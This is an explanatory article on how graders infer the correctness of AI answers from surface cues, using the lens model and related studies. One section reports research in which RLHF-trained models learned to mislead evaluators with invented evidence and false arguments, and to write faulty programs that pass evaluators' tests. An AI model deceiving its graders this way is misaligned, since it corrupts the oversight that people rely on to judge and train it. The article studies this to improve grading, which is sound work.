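# Which surface features of AI answers still signal correctness, and which graders should learn to discount

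## How a grader infers correctness from visible cues

Companies that build AI models and researchers who test them pay specialists to grade the models' answers, and use the scores to compare models or train new ones. For example, a chemist scores answers about reaction mechanisms, and a tax lawyer scores answers about trusts. The work resembles marking exams or reviewing a colleague's report, and graders bring to it habits they formed on human writing.

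A pharmacologist has fifteen minutes to grade a two-page answer on how to adjust the doses of five drugs for a patient with failing kidneys. The answer makes about forty separate claims. She has time to recompute one dose and look up one interaction, which are content checks because they test what the answer states. For the other claims she relies on surface cues, which are features of form she can see without checking any claim. The answer is long, mentions exceptions, uses "creatinine clearance" where a layperson would write "kidney function", and covers the drugs one by one under clear headings. In twenty years of reading reports by students and colleagues, she has found that those with such features are more often correct, because people who know the subject tend to write that way.

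A grader's score will be accurate only if the visible features she relies on still correlate with correctness in the answers she is grading, and if she gives each feature about the weight it deserves. Psychologists have a long-standing method for measuring the correlation and her weighting separately.

### The lens model

The lens model describes judgments about something the judge cannot observe directly. The criterion is what is being judged, which here is whether the answer is correct, established independently of the grader. The judgment is the grader's score. The cues are features of the answer that the grader can observe and may take as signs of correctness. The usual diagram places the cues between the criterion and the judgment, with lines that fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge on the judgment, like rays passing through a lens.

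Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, developed the lens model for visual perception. The eye receives only an image, not the object's size or distance, and many different objects could produce the same image. Wolf (2003) quotes Brunswik's acknowledgement that two papers by his colleague Fritz Heider, from 1926 and 1930, laid the ground for the lens analogy. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, call it somewhat misleading to credit Brunswik alone, though later uses of the model depend on experiment and quantification, which were his concern and not Heider's.

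Kenneth Hammond applied the model to expert judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors of the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared their estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation across the ten psychologists was 0.47. A study of grading also needs practising experts, a good number of cases, a list of recorded cues, and a criterion that does not come from the experts.

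An example from Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, helps to fix the two central terms. A tourist on a guided walk through Manhattan guesses the height of one skyscraper after another. She can count floors, and she can compare a tower with its neighbours. Cue validity is how strongly a cue predicts the criterion in a given set of cases. If buildings with more floors are nearly always taller, floor count has high validity. Cue use is how strongly the cue predicts the judgment. If her guesses rise and fall with the number of floors, she uses floor count heavily. (The literature calls the first "ecological validity" and the second "cue utilization".)

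The tourist's use of a cue may not match its validity. If she also guesses high whenever a building has a glass front, but the glass buildings on this walk are no taller than the stone ones, she is using a cue that has no validity. If she never looks at the neighbouring towers, she neglects a cue that would have helped. A cue's validity also depends on the set of cases. In a city where ceiling heights vary a great deal, floor count predicts height less well, even though nothing about the tourist has changed.

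### The lens model equation

To put numbers on this, an analyst collects many cases, records the cues in each, and fits two linear regressions. A linear regression predicts one quantity as a weighted sum of others, with the weights chosen to keep the squared errors as small as possible. The first regression predicts the criterion from the cues:

Y_e = β_e1·X_1 + β_e2·X_2 + … + β_ek·X_k + ε_e

The second predicts the judgment from the same cues:

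Y_s = β_s1·X_1 + β_s2·X_2 + … + β_sk·X_k + ε_s

Y_e is the criterion (e for environment) and Y_s is the judgment (s for subject, the person judging). X_1 to X_k are the k cues, each β is the weight of one cue, and each ε is the part of Y_e or Y_s that the weighted sum doesn't explain. In grading, the first regression estimates how much more often longer answers are correct, and the second estimates how much higher graders score them, when the other recorded cues stay the same.

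A series of papers in 1964 joined the two regressions in a single equation, and the form that L. R. Tucker gave it became standard:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Achievement, r_a, is the correlation between the grader's scores and the criterion, which here is correctness. It is 1 when the scores follow correctness perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation to it.

Predictability, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion and the first regression's predictions. It shows how well the measured cues together predict correctness, regardless of who does the grading.

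Consistency, R_s, is the same quantity for the grader and measures how well the recorded cues together predict her scores. The name is slightly misleading, because a grader who would give every answer the same score twice still gets a low R_s if she relies on something the analyst never recorded. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) labels it "response linearity" in its diagram of the model, which is closer to what R_s measures.

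Matching, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the grader's own weights for the cues favour the same answers as the true weights do.

C is the correlation between the two residuals, ε_e and ε_s. It captures agreement between grader and criterion that the measured cues do not explain. Suppose the analyst has recorded only length and headings. If the pharmacologist recomputes a dose, finds it wrong and marks the answer down, her check contributes to C.

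The equation is an algebraic identity, so it requires no psychological assumption. Least-squares regression splits both scores and correctness into a predicted part and a leftover that is uncorrelated with every cue in the model. Both predictions are built from those cues, so neither leftover correlates with either prediction. Scores and correctness can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their leftovers. If both are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the predicted part of correctness has standard deviation R_e and its leftover has √(1−R_e²). The same holds for scores, with R_s in place of R_e. Multiplying the correlation between the two predicted parts by their standard deviations gives the equation's first term, and doing the same for the leftovers gives the second.

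The first term is a product, so a low value for any factor limits the whole term. Even a grader with perfect weights (G = 1) and perfect consistency (R_s = 1) can achieve at most R_e from the cues. Low achievement is therefore not proof of bad grading, because the cues may carry little information.

G can also fall below zero, which means that the judge's weights favour the wrong cases. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports this for language models judging whether short German chat messages came from students or from an AI. Most of the models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, took long words, many nouns and adjectives, and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI authorship. The messages offered valid cues, but these models weighted them backwards, since the AI messages in that collection were written to sound like a private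 group chat, relied more on verbs and had the more varied vocabulary. For the model Qwen3, G was −0.53 before post-training and −0.61 after it.

The second term is easy to neglect because C and its multiplier are usually small. When R_e and R_s are both near 0.8, a typical level in past studies, the multiplier is a little over a third. It grows as the measured cues become worse at predicting the criterion and the grader's scores. If surface cues predict correctness poorly and the grader does not follow them closely, nearly all of C is added to achievement, and her accuracy depends on what she gains from unrecorded content checks.

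### How well people judge from cues

The broadest benchmark is Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis. They searched some 200 works and kept the 78 that reported full or nearly full lens model statistics, published between 1954 and 2006. These covered 259 task environments, meaning combinations of a judgment task and the conditions under which people performed it. An average environment had 19 judges making 88 judgments each, for a total of almost 320,000. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), rests on a revised sample of 249 environments from 86 papers, so a reader should not mix figures from the two. All the averages here belong to the 2007 working paper, overall and by the number of cues in the task:

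| Cues in the task | Environments | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Putting the overall averages into the equation gives about 0.53, slightly below the 0.55 in the table. The product 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 is about 0.51, and the second term adds about 0.02. The equation holds exactly for one judge and one set of cases, but it need not hold for averages, because the mean of a product equals the product of the means only when the factors are uncorrelated. Matching and consistency correlated at 0.42 across environments, so the mean of G·R_s was 0.66, while the separate means give 0.65. Correcting for this alone brings the total to about 0.54. The indices also come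 from slightly different sets of environments (249 for G, 246 for C), and each data point is already an average over several judges.

An r_a of 0.55 is respectable, but it probably overstates how well graders do. Mean achievement was 0.60 in the 186 environments where people practised the task over blocks of trials. In the 67 without such practice it was 0.44, with matching at 0.70. A specialist who scores many answers but seldom learns which were correct is closer to the second group. Achievement also varied widely, from slightly below zero to 1.00.

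Measurement error has the opposite effect. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for it. In their sample of 31 studies, none of which gave the judges feedback, correcting for measurement error and other flaws of study design raised the values of the lens model components. In grading, random mistakes in the answer key similarly lower both R_e and r_a, through no fault of the grader.

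For anyone who grades text, the most important rows of the table show matching by number of cues. Matching was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three, while predictability and consistency hardly changed. With more cues, people applied their own weights about as consistently, but those weights fitted the task less well. A page of technical prose has far more than three cues, such as length, headings, technical terms, equations, hedges, references, worked steps, and tone.

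It is less certain how well the 0.71 figure applies to grading. The many-cue and few-cue studies also differed in other ways. Every field study in the sample had more than three cues, but only about a quarter of the laboratory studies did. Among the many-cue studies, matching was 0.67 when the experimenter gave judges the cue values and 0.80 when judges had to work out the values, or even find the cues, themselves. A grader reading an answer does the latter, so her matching may be higher than 0.71. But the 0.80 figure comes from only 27 environments, and judges in them were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83).

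Cues in text also overlap, which probably makes the grader less accurate. Long answers contain more technical terms and headings simply because they are long. Karelaia and Hogarth found poorer matching where cues correlated more strongly with one another, even after controlling for the number of cues.

Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for C and for how predictable the tasks were, experts were more consistent than novices but no more accurate. The same controls removed the gap in mean matching, which was 0.68 for experts and 0.83 for novices. C itself was higher in the expert environments, at 0.17 against 0.03 for novices. A formula that applied each judge's own weights with perfect consistency would have an accuracy of roughly G·R_e, which exceeds actual achievement by 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. The likeliest explanation is that experts use information the researchers had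 not recorded, or combine cues in ways that a weighted sum misses, and so make up for most of the accuracy they lose through inconsistency. This explanation is tentative because there were only 27 expert environments, but it is a reason not to treat a specialist's scores as merely a sum of surface cues.

### Limits of the model

The regressions are linear, so they can miss curved relationships. If answers become more reliable as they grow from one paragraph to a page and less reliable beyond that, a straight line through the data may be nearly flat, and length will seem to have no validity even though it has a good deal. If a grader notices this curve and uses it, the resulting accuracy shows up in C, where the analyst cannot distinguish it from the effect of checking content. Correlation also misses constant bias, so a grader who adds two points to every score keeps exactly the same r_a.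 Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the method also in effect penalizes errors symmetrically, whereas in practice passing a wrong dose may be much worse than failing a right one.

The results also depend on which cues the analyst measured. If graders respond to worked steps and the analyst records only word count, the analysis will credit word count, because answers with more steps are longer. Laubrock gives the same warning about the chat-message results, noting that many text properties correlate with one another, so the analysis shows which properties are associated with the judgments but not which ones cause them. Overlap also makes G harder to interpret. When two cues nearly always occur together, a grader who rewards the wrong one makes almost the same predictions as a grader who rewards the right one, and G stays high for both. The mistake can be detected only in answers where one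 cue appears without the other.

The equation describes graders' judgments, not the thinking behind them. Kaufmann and colleagues write that the lens model "is not really a theory" and treat it as a framework for designing studies. It assigns each judge one fixed set of weights, although, as Karelaia and Hogarth concede, people may well use different cues from one case to the next. Scholten and colleagues object most strongly, arguing that the regression approach captures how accurate people end up but misses how they adjust along the way. They propose a model of response times and learning instead, but grant that the regression version may be sufficient for many practical applications. Deciding which features graders over-reward seems to be one of those applications, since it requires knowing which features predict the scores, not how graders reached them.

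Asking graders which cues they use does not settle which cues affect their grades. *Policy capturing*, which estimates from a judge's judgments how much weight she gives each cue, often yields weights that differ from the ones she reports. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people's stated preferences relate to what they reward in AI responses, lists several possible reasons. The judge may lack insight into her own habits, she may apply them unevenly, or she may be describing a quality she perceived, such as thoroughness, while the analyst was counting words.

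## Why cues learned from human answers weaken in machine text

### What graders learn from human work

Graders have good reason to trust surface cues in human writing, and early attempts to automate grading show how strong that reason is. In 1964 Ellis Page, an education researcher at the University of Connecticut, began a project to score school essays by computer. He coined two terms in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that matters to the judge, such as apt word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the share of uncommon words.

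Page's program measured 30 proxes in 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12, and he compared them with ratings from at least four teachers. Average word length correlated with the ratings at 0.51, essay length at 0.32, and the number of very common words at −0.48. A weighted sum of all 30 reached 0.71. The program used almost no information about word order, so shuffling an essay's sentences would have barely changed its score. Yet on a second set of 256 essays, the same proxes predicted teachers' ratings of ideas and content (0.72) slightly better than their ratings of mechanics (0.69). McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy used more refined measures in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality* and found that complex syntax and varied vocabulary were among the three best predictors of experts' essay grades.

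These figures describe cue use more directly than cue validity, because the program predicted teachers' opinions. They also don't show whether teachers rewarded long words or better ideas that happened to come with them. Freedman separated form from ideas in a 1979 experiment, which Mendelsohn and Cumming used as their model in *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions*. Freedman's team rewrote essays to be stronger or weaker in content, organization, sentence structure and mechanics, and 12 raters scored the resulting 96 texts. Content and organization, the latter a surface cue, influenced the scores most, while the effects of mechanics and sentence structure depended on how well organized the essay was.

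Specialists in technical subjects may rely on form even more. Mendelsohn and Cumming asked 26 professors and instructors to rank eight compositions by engineering students who spoke English as a second language, with the quality of ideas held roughly equal. The seven engineering professors consistently ranked good language above good organization. They gave one well-organized but badly worded composition an average rank of 6.9 out of 8, while the language instructors gave it 3.3. The group of engineering professors is small, but of all the raters, its members most resemble a chemist or pharmacologist grading answers in her own field.

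As long as writers produce proxes and trins together, a grader can do well on proxes alone. In *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010) tested a version of e-rater, the testing company ETS's scoring program, that used only features of form. On essays from the GRE, the American graduate admissions test, its scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.76 for one type of essay and 0.79 for the other. Two human raters' scores correlated at 0.79 and 0.74, respectively.

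A 2001 study, *Stumping e-rater*, had already shown how the same approach fails. Powers, Burstein and colleagues told linguists, writing assessors and students how the program worked and which cue words it looked for, then invited them to fool it. The 27 participants wrote 63 essays. The scores of two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, correlated at 0.82, but e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. Writers who expected e-rater to score their essay too high were right in 26 of 30 cases, while those who expected it to score too low were right in 10 of 24. It was evidently easier to fake the proxes than to write well without showing them. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, and some such essays received the top machine score and very low human ones, according to the National Council of Teachers of English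 (NCTE), in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*. Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, describes a program that automated the deception by putting the right proxes into incoherent prose, which then scored well on several engines. ETS later built a filter to flag such essays.

Those writers set out to deceive. In AI answers, proxes and quality can come apart without anyone intending it.

### Polish that costs nothing

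In economics, a signal is a feature that people produce in order to be judged by it. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains when a signal carries information. Suppose some applicants are worth 2 to an employer and others 1, and the employer cannot tell which is which. Each unit of schooling takes effort equivalent to 1 in pay for the less able applicants and 0.5 for the more able. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, reaching 1.5 units raises pay by 1. The more able study because this takes them effort equivalent to only 0.75, while the less able don't because it would take them 1.5. Employers can then identify the able applicants by their schooling, even if the applicants learn nothing from it. But if anyone could get a certificate of that schooling for effort equivalent to 0.1, both groups would get one, and employers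 would learn nothing from it.

Fluent technical prose has worked somewhat like schooling in this model, because a student who doesn't understand how the kidneys clear a drug will struggle to write two confident pages about it. But a language model can produce correct terms and tidy headings as easily for a wrong dosing schedule as for a right one.

Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) analyses the case between Spence's two extremes, where people differ both in the quality that matters and in their skill at gaming the measure. It finds that as the rewards for a good score rise, the score tends to reflect gaming skill more and quality less.

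Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, adapt this idea to AI-assisted writing. A sender writes a pitch, and a receiver tries to infer the sender's expertise from it. Without AI, the quality of the pitch is

s = a + e_n + ε

where a is effort, e_n is expertise and ε is noise. AI adds a further term, e_g, the boost that this particular sender gets from it. If ρ is the correlation between expertise and pitch quality, and σ_n² is the variance of expertise, the receiver's average squared error is (1 − ρ²)·σ_n². Here ρ is simply the cue validity of pitch quality, with expertise as the criterion, so AI makes receivers less accurate when it brings ρ closer to zero.

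Whether it does so depends on who gets the boost. If novices gain about as much as experts, or somewhat more, their pitches become harder to tell apart. If experts gain far more, the gap widens and receivers judge better than before. (They would also judge better if AI helped novices so much that experts stood out by their poor pitches, which the authors think less likely.)

In experiments run in 2023, 343 people wrote cover letters for jobs in data science or consulting, or start-up pitches in retail or education. Each wrote about one field they had experience in and one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to rewrite the text. Then 801 people with hiring or investing experience each read eight texts and estimated how likely it was that the writer had worked in the field. These readers knew whether the writer had had access to ChatGPT.

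ChatGPT raised the texts' reading level from that of a high school senior to about that of a college senior. Evaluators rated the texts slightly higher, at 2.91 out of 5 instead of 2.83. They allowed for the polish, since their average estimate of the chance that a writer was an expert stayed at 45%. But they had more trouble telling experts from novices, and their errors rose by 4% to 9%. They were also willing to pay $2.10 to $2.40 more per text for a background check or market research, which come closer to checking the content.

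The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The 4% to 9% comes from logarithmic measures, and plain squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be chance. Experts' advantage in quality ratings shrank from 0.18 to 0.13 points, a change about as large as the standard error of either figure. Above all, the evaluators were poor judges to begin with. Answering "50%" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, lower than theirs. The published counts imply a correlation of only about 0.07 between their estimates and the truth, so ChatGPT could have reduced their accuracy only slightly.

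### Polish that every answer has

A cue must vary between answers to help graders tell them apart. If nearly all answers are well written, graders can't use good writing to pick out the correct ones, even if it still accompanies correctness to the same degree.

The loss can be calculated. Let r be the correlation between polish and correctness in human answers, and let u be the spread of polish in AI answers as a fraction of its spread in human ones, both measured as standard deviations. Assume that a given step up in polish still goes with the same gain in correctness, and that everything else affecting correctness varies as much as before. If correctness has a standard deviation of 1 in the human answers, the part that polish predicts shrinks from r to ru. The leftover variance stays at 1 − r², so the new total variance is r²u² + 1 − r². Dividing the predicted part by the new standard deviation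 gives the new correlation:

r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

If a cue's correlation is r = 0.40 and its standard deviation shrinks to 0.3 of its original value (u = 0.3), the correlation falls to r' = 0.13, approximately. In the hiring and start-up experiments, the variance of a language-sophistication score fell from 305 to 134, so u was about 0.66. That drop alone would lower a correlation of 0.40 to 0.28.

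Testing specialists call this range restriction and usually treat it as a distortion to remove. Burton and Wang, in *Predicting Long-Term Success in Graduate School*, note that universities seldom admit applicants with low grades, so among admitted students grades seem to predict success less well than they really do. They therefore corrected their correlations. A grader of AI answers has no reason to make that correction, because she has to work within the narrow range.

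Automated scores for machine-written essays can fall in a narrow range. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models from 2023 and 2024 write 200 GRE essays each. On a scale from 0 to 6, the scoring program e-rater gave a 5 to 98% of GPT-4's essays. Human raters, who didn't know that some essays came from AI, divided the same essays almost evenly between 4 and 5. The program's measures of form hardly reflected whatever differences the raters noticed.

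Uniform polish also raises scores overall, an error that correlations don't show. The program gave GPT-4o's essays an average of 5.32, while the human raters gave them 4.67. For Llama, the oldest model, the program's average was 4.04 and the human raters' was 1.82. Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to almost flawless language combined with shallow content.

The formula depends on its assumptions. If polishing shrank all differences between answers in the same proportion, the correlation would not change, because it doesn't depend on scale. The grader would only have to notice finer differences. Real AI editing seems to preserve some differences between texts, even when it pushes them all in one direction. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had several models polish 1,000 abstracts that researchers in China wrote in 2020. Every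 model made the vocabulary denser and the sentences simpler. Abstracts by native English speakers changed in the same way, but the differences between the two groups' writing largely persisted.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train models on what people approve of, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, and a second model learns to imitate the ratings. Training then adjusts the first model so that its outputs score higher with the second. In lens model terms, this increases the cues that raters use, most famously length, whether or not those cues have any validity.

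Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what this training does to the people who judge the outputs. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The model's actual correctness barely improved with training, but evaluators approved of its outputs more often and made more mistakes:

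| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to the same kind of task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

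In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

In the reading task, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. For the programming task, evaluators in a pilot had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators wrote. The programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, although they became less readable. Training on approval can therefore make both surface cues and quick content checks less reliable.

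These figures are dated. They come from small 2023 models with seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. The mechanism does not depend on model size or date, since it requires only that raters reward something other than correctness.

Training could even reverse a cue by adding more of it to wrong answers than to right ones. A correct answer can win approval without embellishment, but when a model can't find the right answer, persuasive form is the main way left to raise the score. Wen and colleagues' error rates are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they don't measure how much of each cue the right and wrong outputs contained.

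### Uneven use of polish

A cue's validity can also change because of which answers end up in the same pile. Suppose a grader receives answers to 100 easy and 100 hard questions, and a model tends to write more elaborately when the question is hard. The numbers below are invented:

| | Polished answers correct | Plain answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
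| Hard questions | 36 of 80 (45%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All questions | 55 of 100 (55%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Polished answers are right more often than unpolished ones among both easy and hard questions. When the two groups are combined, polished answers are right much less often, and the correlation between polish and correctness is −0.27. This reversal occurs entirely because most polished answers are to hard questions. A grader who knows which questions are hard and compares answers only within each group can still treat polish as weak evidence that an answer is right.

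The correlation between vocabulary and quality can also change if weaker authors ask for more help from AI. Lin and colleagues show that uptake is uneven in science, but not that weaker authors use AI more. Across 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024, vocabulary became markedly denser in 2024, especially among authors in countries where English isn't the main language. Average word length rose by about 0.1 characters more in 2.47 million articles by researchers in China than in 331,000 articles by researchers with English names at American and British institutions. This doesn't imply that the research from China is less sound, and the study inferred language background only from names and institutions. But if the papers that receive the most polish differ in quality from the rest for any reason, the correlation will shift, and researchers have found it reversed in scientific manuscripts.

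### Weakened, absent or reversed

A cue should get less weight if its validity has weakened, and none if it has no validity. If its validity has turned negative, the grader first needs to know why, because the sign may flip back with a different mix of questions or a newly trained model. In the range restriction formula, u is never negative, so uniform polish can shrink a positive correlation but can't make it negative. A reversed cue must therefore have another cause, such as the mix of answers or the training.

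How much an old habit harms grading depends on which of these has happened. A grader might give equal weight to polish and to a content check with a validity of 0.50. If the two are uncorrelated and vary equally, her achievement r_a is (v + 0.50)/√2, where v is the validity of polish. With the best possible weights, it would be √(v² + 0.50²).

| Validity of polish | r_a with the old equal weights | r_a if she ignores polish | r_a with the best weights |
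|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (human answers) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.15 (weakened) | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0 (absent) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.27 (reversed) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Her habit is close to ideal for human answers. Once validity has fallen to 0.15, she would do better to ignore polish, although it still carries some information. Weighting it correctly would gain her at most 0.02. With a reversed cue she could gain more (0.57 against 0.50), but only by marking polished answers down, which would hurt her as soon as the sign changed. The table probably overstates the harm where polish has become uniform, because a feature that hardly varies mostly raises all her scores and hardly changes their order.

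Surface cues should also keep some validity in machine text, because whatever makes one model more capable than another may improve both its prose and its reasoning. In the GRE study, newer and stronger models generally scored higher with both e-rater and human raters, and the two sets of average scores correlate at about 0.90 across the ten models. That figure overstates the case for correctness, since the human raters were judging essay quality and may have rewarded polish themselves. Still, e-rater's scores were far more informative across models than among GPT-4's essays alone, where nearly all of them were identical and so gave almost no indication of which essays the human raters preferred.

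Cowgill and colleagues found a similar exception among people. Novices gained more from ChatGPT than experts did among writers from English-speaking countries (the covariance between expertise and gain was −0.034), but experts gained more among writers from other countries (+0.056). The likely reason is that someone who has worked in a field knows its English terms, and so can steer ChatGPT better than a novice who is also struggling with the language. ChatGPT's effect on evaluators' errors was more favourable for writers from these other countries on both measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only one.

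How much the pharmacologist can infer from good writing therefore depends on which models wrote her answers. The better-written answers may well be right more often if half come from a strong model and half from a weak one, but preferring them may not help her find correct answers at all when every answer comes from the same model.

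## Setting up a cue study: the answers, the criterion and the coded cues

To test whether a surface cue still predicts correctness, an analyst needs answers whose correctness is known, a record of each cue in each answer, and enough answers to tell a weak cue from a useless one. The analyst must define "correct" first, because a badly chosen criterion can make a worthless cue look valid.

### Fixing the criterion

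An answer key is enough when a question has a single right result, and an assistant can recompute a dose or a tax bill. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, can settle a mathematical answer once someone has translated it into the program's language. Many expert answers can't be checked in either way, so specialists have to verify them slowly before graders make their quick judgments. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) draws on a project in which two or three mathematicians refereed each AI-written proof of a research-level problem. The resulting set has 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct, which is far too few for a cue study.

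Automatic checking is cheaper but needs checking itself. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic grader for olympiad proofs but relies on human experts for its main results because the grader could not yet fully replace them. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that AI judges tend to over-credit wrong answers when they have no reference answer, while judges given only a reference answer mark down correct answers that it doesn't include. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed all 29 proofs that an AI judge had flagged as wrong and overturned three verdicts. Those three proofs established exactly what the problem asked, but the judge had compared them with a longer human proof that covered an extra case. The experts also checked a random 18 of 371 proofs that the judge had not marked as wrong.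 This second check could find errors the judge had missed, which a review of the flagged proofs alone could not.

It is tempting to avoid all this by taking another grader's overall score as the criterion. But if that grader rewards polish, polish will look valid whether or not it is. Suppose her score is

H = 0.6·T + 0.4·P + 0.69·E

where T is correctness, P is polish and E is noise, all uncorrelated and with a standard deviation of 1. Polish then correlates with her score at 0.40 and with correctness at 0. Agreement between graders won't reveal the problem. A second grader with the same habits would agree with her at 0.52, of which 0.16 comes from their shared taste for polish.

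In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave AI outputs an overall score, and a second group marked specific errors in them. Factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. Even when asked directly about factual errors, the second group reported them less often than the researchers did in a careful check of a subset. The gap widened when the researchers had instructed the model to sound assertive.

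*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for methods that predict whether a model's answer is correct. If errors in the correctness score are unrelated to the predictor, they add noise and at worst pull the result towards chance. If the errors and the predictor both depend on the same feature, the result is biased, and collecting more answers won't remove the bias. Counting an answer's tokens or characters looked competitive with real prediction methods when correctness was scored by word overlap with a reference answer. It came last when AI judges scored correctness, and their scores agreed with human annotators better than word overlap did.

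An automatic criterion can also be good enough to compare models but too rough to judge individual answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored 15 models' answers to legal questions with two automatic methods that were built differently. The methods ranked the models almost identically (a correlation of 0.97), but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.56.

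Long answers can be partly right, so the validity of length as a cue also depends on how the criterion treats partly correct answers. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of being true, whatever the answer's length, an answer with 10 claims has an 82% chance of being entirely correct, and one with 40 claims has a 45% chance. Length then has negative validity if a single error makes an answer wrong, positive validity if the criterion is the number of correct claims, and no validity if it is the share of correct claims. Manrique and colleagues' main score credits additional correct content, which they give as one reason longer answers scored higher.

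The right definition depends on how serious a mistake would be. One wrong dose can make a whole answer dangerous, while a wrong date in its introduction may not matter. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) accounts for this by giving each rubric item one to three points and separately counting the answers that miss a three-point item.

### Signs of correctness and qualities scored for themselves

Some rubrics award points for the same features that graders use as cues. A hospital that wants answers nurses can follow at a glance may give two points out of ten for organization. Organization is then part of the criterion, and a grader who rewards clear headings is following the rubric. If the hospital asks only whether the doses are right, organization is at most a sign of correctness. Accuracy and organization need separate scores, because an analyst who correlates headings with a combined total can't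 tell whether headings predict accuracy or just earn points for organization.

The same feature can be a cue on one question and part of the criterion on another. Manrique and colleagues limited answers to some of their questions to 150 words, which makes length a matter of following instructions. For their open-ended questions, experts wrote reference answers in the order lawyers learn (issue, rule, application, conclusion), but the scoring depended on content, not structure, so an analyst could still test structure as a cue. Some terminology also belongs to the criterion. Naming the statute that governs a case is part of a correct legal answer, while writing "inter alia" for "among other things" is only a cue.

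### Collecting the answers

Human and AI answers should address the same questions. Otherwise, a difference in cue validity between the two groups may come from the questions. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 42 students and eight models answered the same Thai bar exam questions, and the models' answers were mixed with the students' without labels. The students' totals averaged 12.0 out of 30 and the models' averaged 13.1, with similar spreads, so both groups had differences in quality for cues to predict.

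The human answers must also have been written without AI tools. Laubrock could not determine whether any of the students who supplied his chat messages had used them. Answers that predate ChatGPT, or that people wrote under supervision, avoid this problem.

Each model should answer each question several times, because a cue can signal correctness in one comparison but not in another. Comparing models tests whether those that show more of the cue on average are right more often. Comparing questions tests whether a single model is right more often on the questions where it shows more of the cue. Comparing one model's answers to the same question tests whether the cue still signals correctness when the answers differ only through the model's random variation. The invented figures below show how much the results can differ. Each model answers each question 100 times, and the columns separate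 the shorter 50 answers from the longer 50.

| Model and question | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, easy question | 200 words, 70% correct | 300 words, 70% correct |
| Model A, hard question | 300 words, 30% correct | 400 words, 30% correct |
| Model B, easy question | 400 words, 90% correct | 500 words, 90% correct |
| Model B, hard question | 500 words, 60% correct | 600 words, 60% correct |

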